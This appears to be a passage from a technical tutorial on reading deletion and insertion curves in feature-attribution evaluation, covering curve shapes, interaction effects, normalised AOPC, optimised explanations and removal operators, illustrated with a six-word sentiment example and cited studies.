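Measuring interactions pair by pair takes many model runs, so people often try to infer them from the shape of a deletion curve instead. Each shape has several possible causes, so people may be right or wrong when they take a steep start to mean that the top token is decisive, or a flat stretch followed by a sudden drop to mean that the text repeats itself. A few extra runs are often enough to distinguish these causes.

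The basic limit of a deletion curve is that it covers few inputs. A text of *n* tokens has 2ⁿ subsets, and the curve uses *n* + 1 of them, which for 30 tokens is 31 of about a billion. Each token is removed only once, so the curve measures its contribution in a single context, with all the higher-ranked tokens gone and all the lower-ranked ones still present. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) contrasts this with the Shapley value, which combines a feature's contributions in all 2ⁿ⁻¹ contexts, or about 537 million for one token out of 30.

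No single curve can prove that tokens interact. For any deletion curve, a model that adds up fixed token values produces exactly the same curve if each token's value equals the drop at its step. In the six-word example, deleting words in the removal-effect order *never, dull, moving, great, superb, film* gives outputs of 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0. An additive model would give the same outputs if *never* and *superb* were worth 0.4 each, *moving* 0.2 and the other words nothing. Evidence of an interaction has to come from inputs that the curve leaves out.

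### Two tokens and the missing input

A text with two tokens has four possible inputs: the full text, the empty text and each token alone. If token 1 is removed first, the curve covers every input except token 1 alone, and how to interpret the curve depends on the model's output for that missing input.

| Deletion curve, token 1 removed first | Output with token 1 alone | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
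| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | either token suffices |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | only token 2 matters, so the ranking is wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | both tokens are necessary |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | only token 1 matters |

Swapping the order of removal resolves the first ambiguity. Removing token 2 first gives 1, 1, 0 again if either token suffices, but 1, 0, 0 if only token 2 matters. Insertion resolves the second ambiguity. Adding token 1 first to an empty text gives 0, 0, 1 if both tokens are necessary, but 0, 1, 1 if only token 1 matters. With two tokens, these checks are the same test, because both run the model on token 1 alone, the input missing from the original curve.

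In a longer text, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes only one point on the curve, so it takes one extra run. The result applies only to the context at that step. Comparing tokens that are far apart in the ranking takes more runs, because moving one next to the other changes every point in between.

The insertion check can be applied at every step *k*. The deletion curve gives the output without the top *k* tokens, and the insertion curve gives the output with only those tokens. If the two parts of the text contribute independently, the two outputs add up to *f*(*N*) + *f*(∅), which is 1 in the six-word example.

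| Number of top words, *k* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output without the top *k* | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only the top *k* | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is too low at *k* = 1, where the cut separates *never* from *dull* and neither part has the whole phrase. It is too high at *k* = 4, where the cut separates *great* from *superb* and each part has its own copy of the evidence. Anyone who has run both removal directions with the same empty input can calculate these sums without running the model again. But the sums don't show which words are involved, and a cut that splits one pair of each kind can still give exactly 1.

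### Flat stretches

The removal-effect curve is flat at three words, each for a different reason. Two single-word measurements tell them apart:

| Word | Why the curve is flat | Removal effect | Addition effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | its partner *never* is already gone | 0.4 | 0 |
| great | *superb* is still there | 0 | 0.4 |
| film | the model doesn't use it | 0 | 0 |

Two zeros are not quite enough to call a word irrelevant, because all four words of "never dull, not boring" have two zeros even though they matter. To count as irrelevant, a word like *film* should also have no effect in a few shortened versions of the text.

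Flat stretches can also come from how the experimenter draws the curve. A probability close to 1 may hardly move while the log-odds fall steadily, so it helps to plot both. Removing several tokens per step can also flatten the curve, because the effects of a token that supports the prediction and one that opposes it can cancel out. *Tracing the Evidence* divides the tokens of an image and a prompt into at most 20 groups, ranked by absolute score. This saves a lot of computation but can put strong supporting and strong opposing tokens in the same group. Removing the members of a flat group one at a time would reveal any cancellation.

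### Early drops and late cliffs

A drop at the first step is the top token's removal effect. The token may act alone, like *moving*, or as half of a phrase, like *never*. Its addition effect distinguishes the two cases, since *moving* adds 0.2 to an empty text and *never* adds nothing.

The drop may also be a reaction to the damaged input. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, tested this on image classifiers. They trained some classifiers on images with random pixels and small squares set to zero, which is how their test removes pixels. When they removed the most important pixels first, the output of these classifiers fell more slowly than that of classifiers with ordinary training. They conclude that artefacts had caused part of the original drop. But the extra training may also have changed what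 the classifiers rely on, as with language models trained on incomplete texts.

For a model already in use, a simpler check is to remove a few random tokens instead of the top one. If the output falls just as much, the drop depends little on which token is removed. Repeating the removal with a second operator is also worthwhile.

A late cliff, such as the drop at *superb*, has at least three possible causes. *Superb* may be the last copy of some redundant evidence, the ranking may have put an important word too low, or the remaining text may be too short for the model to handle. Two runs help to separate them:

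1. Remove *superb* from the full text. If the output falls, the ranking put it too low. Here the output stays at 1.0, so the word matters only once others have gone.
2. Go back to the point just before the cliff, where the text is *superb film*, and remove *film* instead. If the output collapsed anyway, the length of the text would be the likely cause. Here it stays at 0.4, so the cliff belongs to *superb*.

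Neither run shows that *great* is the other copy. To find that out, one can put back the words removed before *superb*, one at a time, and check which one makes removing *superb* harmless.

### Rises

A curve rises when the removed token was lowering the output. The usual explanation is that the token was negative evidence, meaning it counted against the prediction. For example, a sentiment classifier will probably give a film review that says "great but dull" a higher positive score once "dull" is removed.

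A word can lower the output in a shortened text and raise it in the full one. Suppose a classifier gives the text "never dull" a score of 0.8, "dull" alone 0.2, and both "never" alone and the empty text 0.5. Removing *never* first lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.2, and then removing *dull* raises it to 0.5. But removing only *dull* from the full text lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5, so *dull* supports the prediction when *never* is present. A rise in the curve therefore shows that a word is negative evidence in the full text only if removing that word alone from the full text also raises the score.

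Negative evidence can also be present without making the curve rise. Brocki and Chung removed pixels in order of increasing importance score, starting with the negative ones. The output of ordinary classifiers fell immediately, but the output of classifiers trained on masked images rose at first, while the negative pixels were being removed. Removing pixels in random order produced no such rise. Brocki and Chung suspect that masking lowered the ordinary classifiers' output more than removing the negative evidence raised it.

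Masked training changed which explanations looked better. The measure for photographs of food was the area between the two removal directions, where larger is better. With ordinary training, integrated gradients gave an area of 11.6 with signed scores and 22.6 with absolute ones, which suggests that the signs were misleading. With masked training, the signed scores gave 67.7 and the absolute ones 29.4.

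A rise at the end of the curve is harder to interpret. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) masked 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the reasoning that two vision-language models had written, and asked the models how confident they were. Confidence fell modestly up to 75% and rose again at 100%, sometimes above its original level. The paper argues that a model that really evaluated its reasoning would become steadily less confident as more of it was masked.

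That expectation is too strict, since redundant reasoning would leave confidence unchanged for a while. Comparing the two endpoints gives better evidence because the result doesn't depend on the order of removal. The models were about as confident with no reasoning as with all of it. The rise doesn't show that the last quarter of the reasoning counted against the answer, because a fragment may lower confidence more than having no reasoning does. Masking only that quarter would test this.

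Unrealistic inputs can also raise a curve. Hama and colleagues trained a network to predict the combined mass of two electrons from 16 measurements of a particle collision. They took two real collisions and replaced the measurements of one with those of the other, one at a time. Many of the measurements are calculated from each other, so the mixtures are often physically impossible. For one pair of collisions, the area between the curve and a straight line joining its endpoints was over 150, compared with an average of about 30, because the network made extreme predictions for some mixtures. The attribution methods had correctly identified the measurements responsible for those predictions, but the peak is weak evidence of how the network treats real collisions.

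### Curves that cannot rise

Some metrics remove rises from the curve before calculating the area. *Tracing the Evidence* first rescales the deletion curve so that the full input has the value 1 and the fully perturbed input 0. It then replaces each value with the lowest so far and limits the result to between 0 and 1. *FRInGe* (2026), which explains image classifiers, uses the same kind of correction for one of its scores, but for another it only limits the values to that range.

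For "never dull", the outputs 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 become 1, −1, 0 after rescaling, and both methods of correction turn them into 1, 0, 0. This is the ambiguous two-token curve from before, which could mean either that both words are necessary or that only *never* matters. The correction removes the evidence that *dull* alone pulls the score down.

An accidental dip can also improve an explanation's score under this correction. Suppose the outputs are 1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0, where the 0.2 is a reaction to one badly damaged input. The correction changes the curve to 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, which reduces the area under it from 0.60 to 0.275. A lower deletion area counts as better, so this one odd output makes the explanation look much more faithful.

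Bounded scores are easier to compare across texts, and small rises are often noise. But the corrected curve no longer shows whether the output fell steadily, which a removal test could otherwise reveal. Publishing the raw curve, or at least its largest rise, would avoid the problem.

### Crossings

Two curves can cross even if no tokens interact. Suppose three words add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to a model's score, for a total of 0.6. Removing them in the order 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.3, 0.2 and then 0. Removing them in the order 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4, 0.1 and then 0. The first curve is lower after one removal and the second is lower after two, because both rankings are imperfect.

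A crossing is evidence of joint effects only if the ranking whose curve is overtaken is based on removal effects, as it was for Ancona and colleagues. A crossing between LIME and attention, for example, isn't evidence of joint effects.

When tokens interact, there may be no ranking that is best at every size. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that the ranking with the best area is also best at every size if the best set of each size contains the best set of the size below. Additive models meet this condition, but the six-word example doesn't, because *moving* is in the best pair to remove and not in the best three. The best pair is *moving* and either *never* or *dull*, and removing them lowers the score to 0.4. The best three are *great*, *superb* and either *never* or *dull*, and removing them lowers the score to 0.2.

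| Order of removal | Output after 0 to 6 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| never, moving, great, superb, dull, film | 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.767 |
| never, great, superb, moving, dull, film | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.767 |

The two curves cross, yet their word orders tie for the highest AOPC possible with these six words. Which order is better depends on whether the reader wants to know the two or the three most influential words.

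### Averages over many texts

Published curves are usually averages. Brocki and Chung average theirs over 5,000 or 10,000 images. Averaging reduces noise, but it can create shapes that no individual curve has. The following example uses two explanations, A and B. Half of the texts have one decisive word, and the other half have two interchangeable ones.

| Texts | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals, ranking A | Ranking B |
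|---|---|---|
| One decisive word | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Two interchangeable words | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Average | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

With ranking A, every text loses its whole score in a single step, half of them at step 1 and half at step 3. But the average declines gradually, as if each text contained several moderately important words, and with more kinds of text it would look like a smooth slope. The average curves for A and B cross, although the curves for each kind of text do not. A always does at least as well as B on texts with one decisive word, and B always does at least as well as A on texts with two interchangeable ones.

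Average areas hide the same differences. The two Portuguese requests from Brom and Weigang have a mean deletion area of 0.52, although one area is close to 0 and the other close to 1.

The easiest remedy is to plot a sample of individual curves next to the average. Another is to record the largest drop in each text's curve as a share of its total fall. In the example, that share is 100% for every text but only 50% for the average curve for ranking A.

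### How interactions enter the area

Hama and colleagues worked out exactly how single effects and interactions contribute to the area. Their formula uses the Möbius terms *m*_T, the part of the output that each set of tokens adds beyond its smaller subsets. In an insertion test, the term for a set enters the output when the last of its tokens arrives, and it stays until the end. Adding up the outputs at all *n* + 1 points therefore gives

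insertion sum = Σ (*n* − last(*T*) + 1) × *m*_T,

where last(*T*) is the position of the set's last token in the ranking. In a deletion test, a term drops out as soon as the first of its tokens leaves, so

deletion sum = Σ first(*T*) × *m*_T.

The empty set counts at every point, so its weight is *n* + 1 in both sums. For the removal-effect order of the six-word example, the deletion sum is

1 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.4 = 3.0.

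The terms belong to *never* with *dull*, *moving*, *great*, *superb*, and *great* with *superb*. The points on the curve also add up to 3.0.

The terms for *great* and the redundant pair cancel out because both disappear when *great* is removed, so only the position of *superb* affects the total. For the complementary pair, only the position of *never* matters, because it is removed first. In this removal order, each pair has the same effect on the area as one independent word worth 0.4 at the position of *superb* or *never*, so an area can't show which kind of dependence a text contains, or whether it contains any.

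The formula also explains why ranking tokens by their Shapley values doesn't always give the best area. In an example by Hama and colleagues, three features contribute 3, 2 and 1 separately, and the first two overlap. With an overlap of 1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the features in that order gives curve values of 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Inserting the third feature before the second gives 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, which is a larger area, because the second feature adds only 0.5 once the first is present, while the third still adds 1.

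Random orders give more direct evidence of interactions. If tokens contribute independently, the average over all orders is a straight line from the output for the full text to the output for the empty text. Hama and colleagues show that interactions bend this average, and that a set of size |*T*| contributes

(*n* + 1)/2 × (1 − |*T*|)/(|*T*| + 1) × *m*_T

to the summed distance above the line. A redundant pair has a negative term, so it pushes the average above the line, and a complementary pair pulls it below. The average over all 720 orders of the six-word example is straight only because the two pairs cancel out.

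In the collision data, random orders gave an average area of about 3.8 above the line when the two collisions were a random pair. These orders don't come from a ranking, so a bad ranking can't cause such a bend, but saturation and extreme responses to unrealistic inputs still can. Most evaluations already include random orders as a control, so this check needs no extra runs, although a reliable average takes many orders.

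### The strongest claim for each shape

The claims below require raw outputs from one text. Those in the last column also require the result to hold with a second removal operator.

| Shape | What the curve alone supports | What a further check can add |
|---|---|---|
| Drop at the first step | Removing this token from the full text lowers the output | An equal addition effect suggests that the token acts alone; an addition effect of zero means that it needs others |
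| Flat stretch | Removing these tokens changes nothing once the higher-ranked ones are gone | A positive removal effect means that a token has lost its partner; a positive addition effect with no removal effect means that it has a substitute |
| Late cliff | The output depends on this token in the shortened text | If the token has no removal effect in the full text, the tokens removed earlier can make up for its loss |
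| Rise | The token lowers the output in the shortened text | A negative removal effect means that it also counts against the prediction in the full text |
| Crossing | Neither ranking is better at every step | If the ranking that falls behind is based on removal effects, some tokens have joint effects |
| Bend in the average over random orders | Contributions are not purely additive on this output scale | If the bend remains in log-odds, saturation of the probabilities is not the only cause |

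## Using area scores to judge explanations

Papers on feature attribution often compare explanations by their area scores and treat the one with the best score as the most faithful. A better score can come from a better ranking of the tokens, but it can also come from differences in the model, the removal operator or the amount of text removed. The comparison is easiest to trust when only the rankings differ.

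### How the model affects the score

Edin and colleagues show how the model affects area scores, using two linear models that each add up four inputs and return 1.0 when all four are present. The inputs contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Ranking the inputs by these contributions is perfectly faithful in both cases. Removing them one by one in that order lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.50 for the first model and 0.35 for the second. The second model gets better scores only because it relies on fewer inputs.

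Interactions move the scores further. Edin and colleagues also built two models, each with two pairs of inputs, one pair worth 0.7 and the other 0.3. In the OR model either input of a pair is enough, and in the AND model both are necessary. They tried every removal order, and the AOPC ranged from 0.325 to 0.6 for the OR model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the AND model. The worst ranking for the AND model scores higher than the best ranking for the OR model. This is because the AND model's output drops as soon as one input of a pair is removed, while the OR model's output drops only once both are removed, and no explanation can change that.

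Trained classifiers differ just as much. On the same short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp and about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that compare raw scores across models, including Hase and colleagues' work on removal operators.

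### Normalised AOPC

Their remedy is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest AOPC that any order can reach for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The perfect rankings of the two linear models now both score 1. In the six-word example, the highest AOPC is 0.767. The lowest is 0.40, for the order *film, great, never, dull, moving, superb*, which leaves one copy of the redundant evidence until the end. The removal-effect order's score of 0.667 therefore becomes (0.667 − 0.40)/(0.767 − 0.40), or 0.73.

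The exact version finds the two limits by trying all *n*! orders, and Edin and colleagues used it only for texts of up to 12 words. It can be done with less computation, because the outputs for all 2ⁿ subsets are enough to score every order, as in the tests by Brom and Weigang. A 12-word text needs 4,096 model runs this way, although it has 479 million orders.

For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds an order one token at a time and keeps only the *B* best partial orders at each step. This takes about *Bn*² model runs for each limit. With *B* = 5, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on BERT, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. A beam of 5 was enough for most datasets, but models trained on AG-News, a collection of news articles, needed a beam of 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect this is due to interactions in which the output falls only once several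 words have been removed. That is plausible, because removing the first copy of a redundant pair doesn't lower the output, so a narrow beam may drop that order before it reaches the second copy. The search then underestimates the highest score, and a good explanation can get a normalised score above 1.

Edin and colleagues tested twelve models and eight attribution methods on five datasets. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between the raw and normalised rankings on the longer texts. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Each cell gives the value for comprehensiveness first, then sufficiency.

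| Dataset | Ranking of models | Ranking of attribution methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87, 0.47 | 0.97, 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89, 0.43 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93, 0.72 | 0.99, 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25, 0.67 | 0.90, 0.83 |

Normalisation changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of methods, except for sufficiency on SNLI. Edin and colleagues conclude that raw scores are adequate for comparing methods on one model, although they don't rule out exceptions.

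Rescaling can change which method has the higher average score across texts, even though it can't reorder two explanations of the same text. Suppose method A scores 0.80 and 0.30 on two texts, and method B scores 0.70 and 0.35. A has the higher average. If the possible range is 0.1 to 0.9 for the first text and 0.3 to 0.4 for the second, A's normalised scores are 0.875 and 0, and B's are 0.75 and 0.5, so B now has the higher average. Raw averages give more weight to texts where the order of removal makes a large difference, while normalised averages weight all texts equally. Either can be reasonable, but a text with a very narrow range may add mostly noise to a normalised average.

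Normalisation also doesn't give random rankings the same score on every model:

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Average of random orders | Highest AOPC | Random average after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First linear model | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Second linear model | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| OR pairs | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| AND pairs | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.67 |
| Six-word example | 0.40 | 0.583 | 0.767 | 0.50 |

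A normalised score of 0.5 is better than chance for the OR model and worse than chance for the AND model. Comparing models therefore still requires the random control. In the six-word example, the removal-effect order's score of 0.73 is slightly less than halfway from a random order's score to the best order's score.

The normalised scores still differed a lot between models. DecompX, which traces contributions through every layer of a transformer, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa on long Yelp reviews, with both models trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suspect that the methods' assumptions, such as independence between features, hold less well for the RoBERTa model, but they haven't tested this.

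### Searching for the highest score

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, argue for using the order with the best score as the explanation if a search can find it. Leave-one-out already does this for a test that removes only the top token. For whole curves, they used beam search to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They tested it on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier with sentences averaging 19 words.

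| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

With a beam of 100, the search took 4.4 seconds, slightly less than LIME. With a beam of 1, it took 0.4 seconds and still reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717. Zhou and Shah argue that anyone who accepts these metrics as measures of quality has no reason to prefer an explanation that scores lower. By the same reasoning, someone who rejects the explanation found by the search despite its score can't use that score to show that LIME is better than SHAP.

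The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A search that maximises comprehensiveness will score high on it whether or not the resulting explanation is faithful, so the score of 0.740 shows only that the search worked. Zhou and Shah offer three kinds of evidence in reply.

They first scored the explanations on metrics that the search had not targeted. Changing the predicted label required removing the fewest words when the searched explanation chose them, 25.2% of the text compared with 28.1% for LIME. Removing a single word changed the label slightly less often with the searched explanation than with LIME or occlusion. These results are reassuring but not independent, since all of these metrics remove words in the same way and test the same model.

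They then added random noise to the rankings. If the search had exploited unusual reactions to particular fragments of text, swapping a few words in the ranking should have lowered its scores sharply. Its scores fell slightly faster than those of the other methods, but the explanation found by search still scored higher on comprehensiveness when the noise had a standard deviation of four positions.

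The third test is the most informative because it doesn't depend on removing words. Zhou and Shah randomised the labels of the sentences, so that the original words no longer predicted them, and then planted new words that did. They trained models on this data and checked how many of the planted words each explanation ranked at the top. For single planted words, the search, LIME and occlusion found all of them. For whole planted sentences that appeared in only one class, the search found 92% of the words and LIME found 84%. When both classes had planted sentences, the search found 67%, while LIME and occlusion each found 72%. With replaced words in both classes, the search found 60% and SHAP found 65%.

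The search therefore seems to produce explanations about as good as the established ones. It leads clearly in the area scores but not in the planted-word test, so a gap like 0.740 versus 0.682 is weak evidence that one explanation is more faithful than another. Zhou and Shah also point out that the search returns only a ranking, which doesn't show whether the first word matters slightly or much more than the second.

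#### What the best order looks like

In the six-word example, maximising comprehensiveness alone gives a misleading explanation. Every order with the highest AOPC, 0.767, starts with *never* or *dull* and puts the other fifth or last, because removing the second word has no further effect once the first is gone. A reader who saw the order *never, great, superb, moving, dull, film* would conclude that *dull* hardly matters, although the model's output depends equally on both words.

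The target that Zhou and Shah chose avoids this problem. By the formulas of Hama and colleagues, a pair with the term *m*, whose words are at positions *a* and *b* of *n*, adds

(*n* + 1 − *a* − *b*) × *m*

to the difference between the summed insertion and deletion outputs. Two independent words worth *m*/2 each would add exactly the same amount. So if a model has no interactions beyond pairs, the order with the largest difference is the order of the Shapley values. In the six-word example, all 120 orders with *film* in last place tie for the best score. The target correctly separates *film* from the other words, but it is indifferent to whether a word acts alone, has a substitute or needs a partner.

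### Optimising curve areas directly

Other evidence is less favourable to optimised scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that simple methods reached much better and sometimes near-optimal scores on metrics for selected passages of text, without producing passages that anyone would reasonably call more faithful. The paper argues that a metric can serve as a benchmark only if optimising it brings real improvement, as lowering error on image benchmarks did in computer vision, and that these metrics don't meet that requirement.

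Recent work on images optimises the curves with gradients, which is difficult because a small change in the scores usually leaves the ranking, and so the area, unchanged. Møller and colleagues get around this with a method called Ra-NEM. For each training image, they draw a number *k* at random, keep the *k* pixels with the highest scores and measure how probable the original class still is. They add random noise to the scores and use a smooth substitute for the cut-off, so they can calculate a gradient and adjust the network that produces the scores. Because *k* varies, the training improves the whole curve. Once trained, the network explains a new image in about 4 milliseconds, without a search.

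Across four image classifiers, Ra-NEM had an average insertion area minus deletion area of 0.494, compared with 0.422 for the image method *RISE*. It ranked first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, an older network, where it scored 0.139 below *RISE*. Training for a metric evidently doesn't guarantee the best score on it, perhaps because Ra-NEM predicts each explanation instead of optimising it for the individual image. Ra-NEM also did well on another measure, the smallest share of an image that must be replaced to change the predicted class. On ResNet50 this share was 16.8%, compared with 24.2% for *RISE*. However, this measure is also a removal test, like the first of Zhou and Shah's tests.

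*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method on a smooth version of both areas and argues that the method remains "causally grounded" because the training signal comes from the model's own responses to altered images. But the model may compute its response to an altered image differently from its response to the original.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised the insertion curve for each image separately and got the highest insertion areas of all the methods they compared, but the resulting maps were fragmented and noisy. To find the internal channels that supported the classifier's prediction on the original image, they switched off channels one at a time, most damaging first, until the probability of the predicted class had fallen by half. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels switched off, and the optimised maps kept about 79%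 to 82% of their insertion score. The selected pixels had therefore produced the prediction largely through other parts of the network, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. The same optimisation could also produce the target prediction from a completely black image.

They reduced the problem by blocking any optimisation step that would move the network's internal activations further from their values on the original image. The new maps were more coherent and depended more on the original channels, but had somewhat lower insertion scores.

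The experiment shows that a misleading explanation can have the highest area, but not how often this happens with text. The image method can fade thousands of pixels in and out by small amounts, while a search over a sentence can only keep or remove whole words, which leaves less room for such effects. But they can still occur. When Feng and colleagues shortened a question to the single word "did", their model became more confident in its answer, so "did" would score very well in an insertion test.

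### Why the two removal directions disagree

A single score also doesn't show whether it came from removing the named words or keeping only those words, and the two tests can rank explanations differently. Suppose two explanations of the six-word text each name one word. Removing *never* lowers the score by 0.4 and removing *great* doesn't lower it, so *never* scores higher on comprehensiveness. Keeping only *great* preserves 0.4 of the score and keeping only *never* preserves nothing, so *great* scores higher on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. They conclude that the choice of metric partly determines which explanation will look more faithful.

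#### The removal operator

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, attribute much of the disagreement to the removal operator. They ranked eight attribution methods on small photographs from CIFAR-10, removing either the most or the least important pixels first and retraining the classifier after removal, as in ROAR. When they filled the gaps with a fixed colour, the rankings from the two removal orders had a correlation of −0.01. One version of integrated gradients came last among four related methods under one order and first under the other.

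Their explanation is that the shape of the removed area reveals the class. If a method always highlights the object, the removed area may be shaped like a bird or a ship, and the retrained classifier can use that outline instead of the remaining pixels. They trained a classifier on the outlines alone, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. This leakage makes a good method look bad in most-important-first removal, because accuracy stays high after the important pixels are removed.

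Rong and colleagues therefore made the gaps hard to spot. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and added a little noise. The correlation between the two directions rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it. The rankings with and without retraining became so similar that Rong and colleagues recommend skipping it. The resulting procedure, which they call ROAD ("remove and debias"), takes less than 1% of the time that ROAR needs.

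Leakage can't be the whole explanation, since a classifier that wasn't retrained hasn't learned what the outlines mean. Its two rankings probably disagreed because a patch of fixed colour looks unlike anything in the training images, and the smoother filling reduced this problem as well as leakage. Text has no close equivalent of this filling, because a missing word isn't an average of its neighbours. Infilling with a language model comes closest, but it can restore the removed meaning.

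#### Information that high- and low-ranked features share

Some disagreement remained under ROAD, and Rong and colleagues suggest that perfect agreement may not be desirable. In *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023), Qin, Amariucai and colleagues argue that the disagreement is inherent. In their example, one explanation of a photograph of a ship marks pixels scattered across the picture, and another marks one area completely. Removing the marked pixels first does little damage in the scattered case, because their unmarked neighbours contain much the same information, so the compact explanation looks better. Removing the unmarked pixels first makes the scattered explanation look better, because something remains of every part of the picture.

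The six-word example supports Qin and colleagues because the two directions disagree even without leakage or unfamiliar inputs. If *film* is last, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is 0.167 whatever the order of the other five words, so reordering them to improve comprehensiveness worsens sufficiency by the same amount.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
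|---|---|---|
| never, great, superb, moving, dull, film | 0.767 | 0.60 |
| never, dull, moving, great, superb, film | 0.667 | 0.50 |
| great, never, dull, moving, superb, film | 0.567 | 0.40 |

The last ranking has the best sufficiency of all 720 orders, but its comprehensiveness is below the random average of 0.583. Removing both copies of the redundant evidence and only half of the phrase destroys the prediction quickly, whereas preserving it with few words requires keeping the whole phrase and only one copy. No ranking is therefore best on both measures for this sentence. Zhou and Shah suggest that an explanation can be optimally comprehensive and sufficient, because their search came first on both measures, and that may be true of many other sentences.

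The two accounts are compatible. If changing the operator makes the directions agree, the original operator probably caused the disagreement. If they still disagree under several operators, the features probably share information or depend on each other, and the disagreement is useful evidence of joint effects.

Qin and colleagues would replace the area with two numbers for a fixed number of selected features: the accuracy achievable with only those features and the accuracy achievable without them. They consider one explanation better than another only if it is at least as good on both, and otherwise call the two incomparable. They train a network to fill in the missing features before measuring either accuracy, so their method is harder to apply than an ordinary removal test. Reporting the two numbers separately is easy, though, and prevents a gain in one from hiding a loss in the other.

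### Soft removal and the amount of text kept

Area scores use only the ranking of the tokens. Two explanations that rank "like" above "movie" get the same score, even if one treats the words as almost equally important and the other gives "like" nearly all the importance. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that use each token's importance score. For soft sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.7 keeps each number in its embedding with a probability of 0.7, and the other numbers become zero. For soft comprehensiveness, the same token keeps each number with a probability of 0.3. Part of every token's embedding usually remains, which should also make the inputs less unfamiliar to the model.

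Zhao and Aletras judge a metric by how often it scores a real explanation above a random one. Across four datasets and five attribution methods, soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases and ordinary comprehensiveness in 39.4%. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. The soft versions are better, but 52.9% is barely above the 50% expected by chance. A value below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a metric scores random explanations higher, because ties count as failures and the ordinary metrics may produce many of them. Some of the real explanations may also have been poor.

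Huang and Chan found a flaw in the soft metrics. An explanation with higher scores overall keeps more of the text, so it gets a better soft sufficiency even if its scores contain no information. The six-word example shows the effect if each word stays or goes as a whole:

| Explanation | Expected number of words kept | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every word | 3 | 0.50 |
| Shapley values (0.2 for five words, 0 for *film*) | 1 | 0.20 |
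| Shapley values raised to 0.6 (*film* still 0) | 3 | 0.60 |

The first explanation gives no information about the words but scores better than the Shapley values, 0.50 to 0.20. When both explanations keep three words on average, the Shapley values score better because they leave out the unhelpful word *film*.

The correction by Huang and Chan works in the same way. They raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

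(1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ^α = π.

This leaves the ranking unchanged and makes every method keep the same expected share of the text. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

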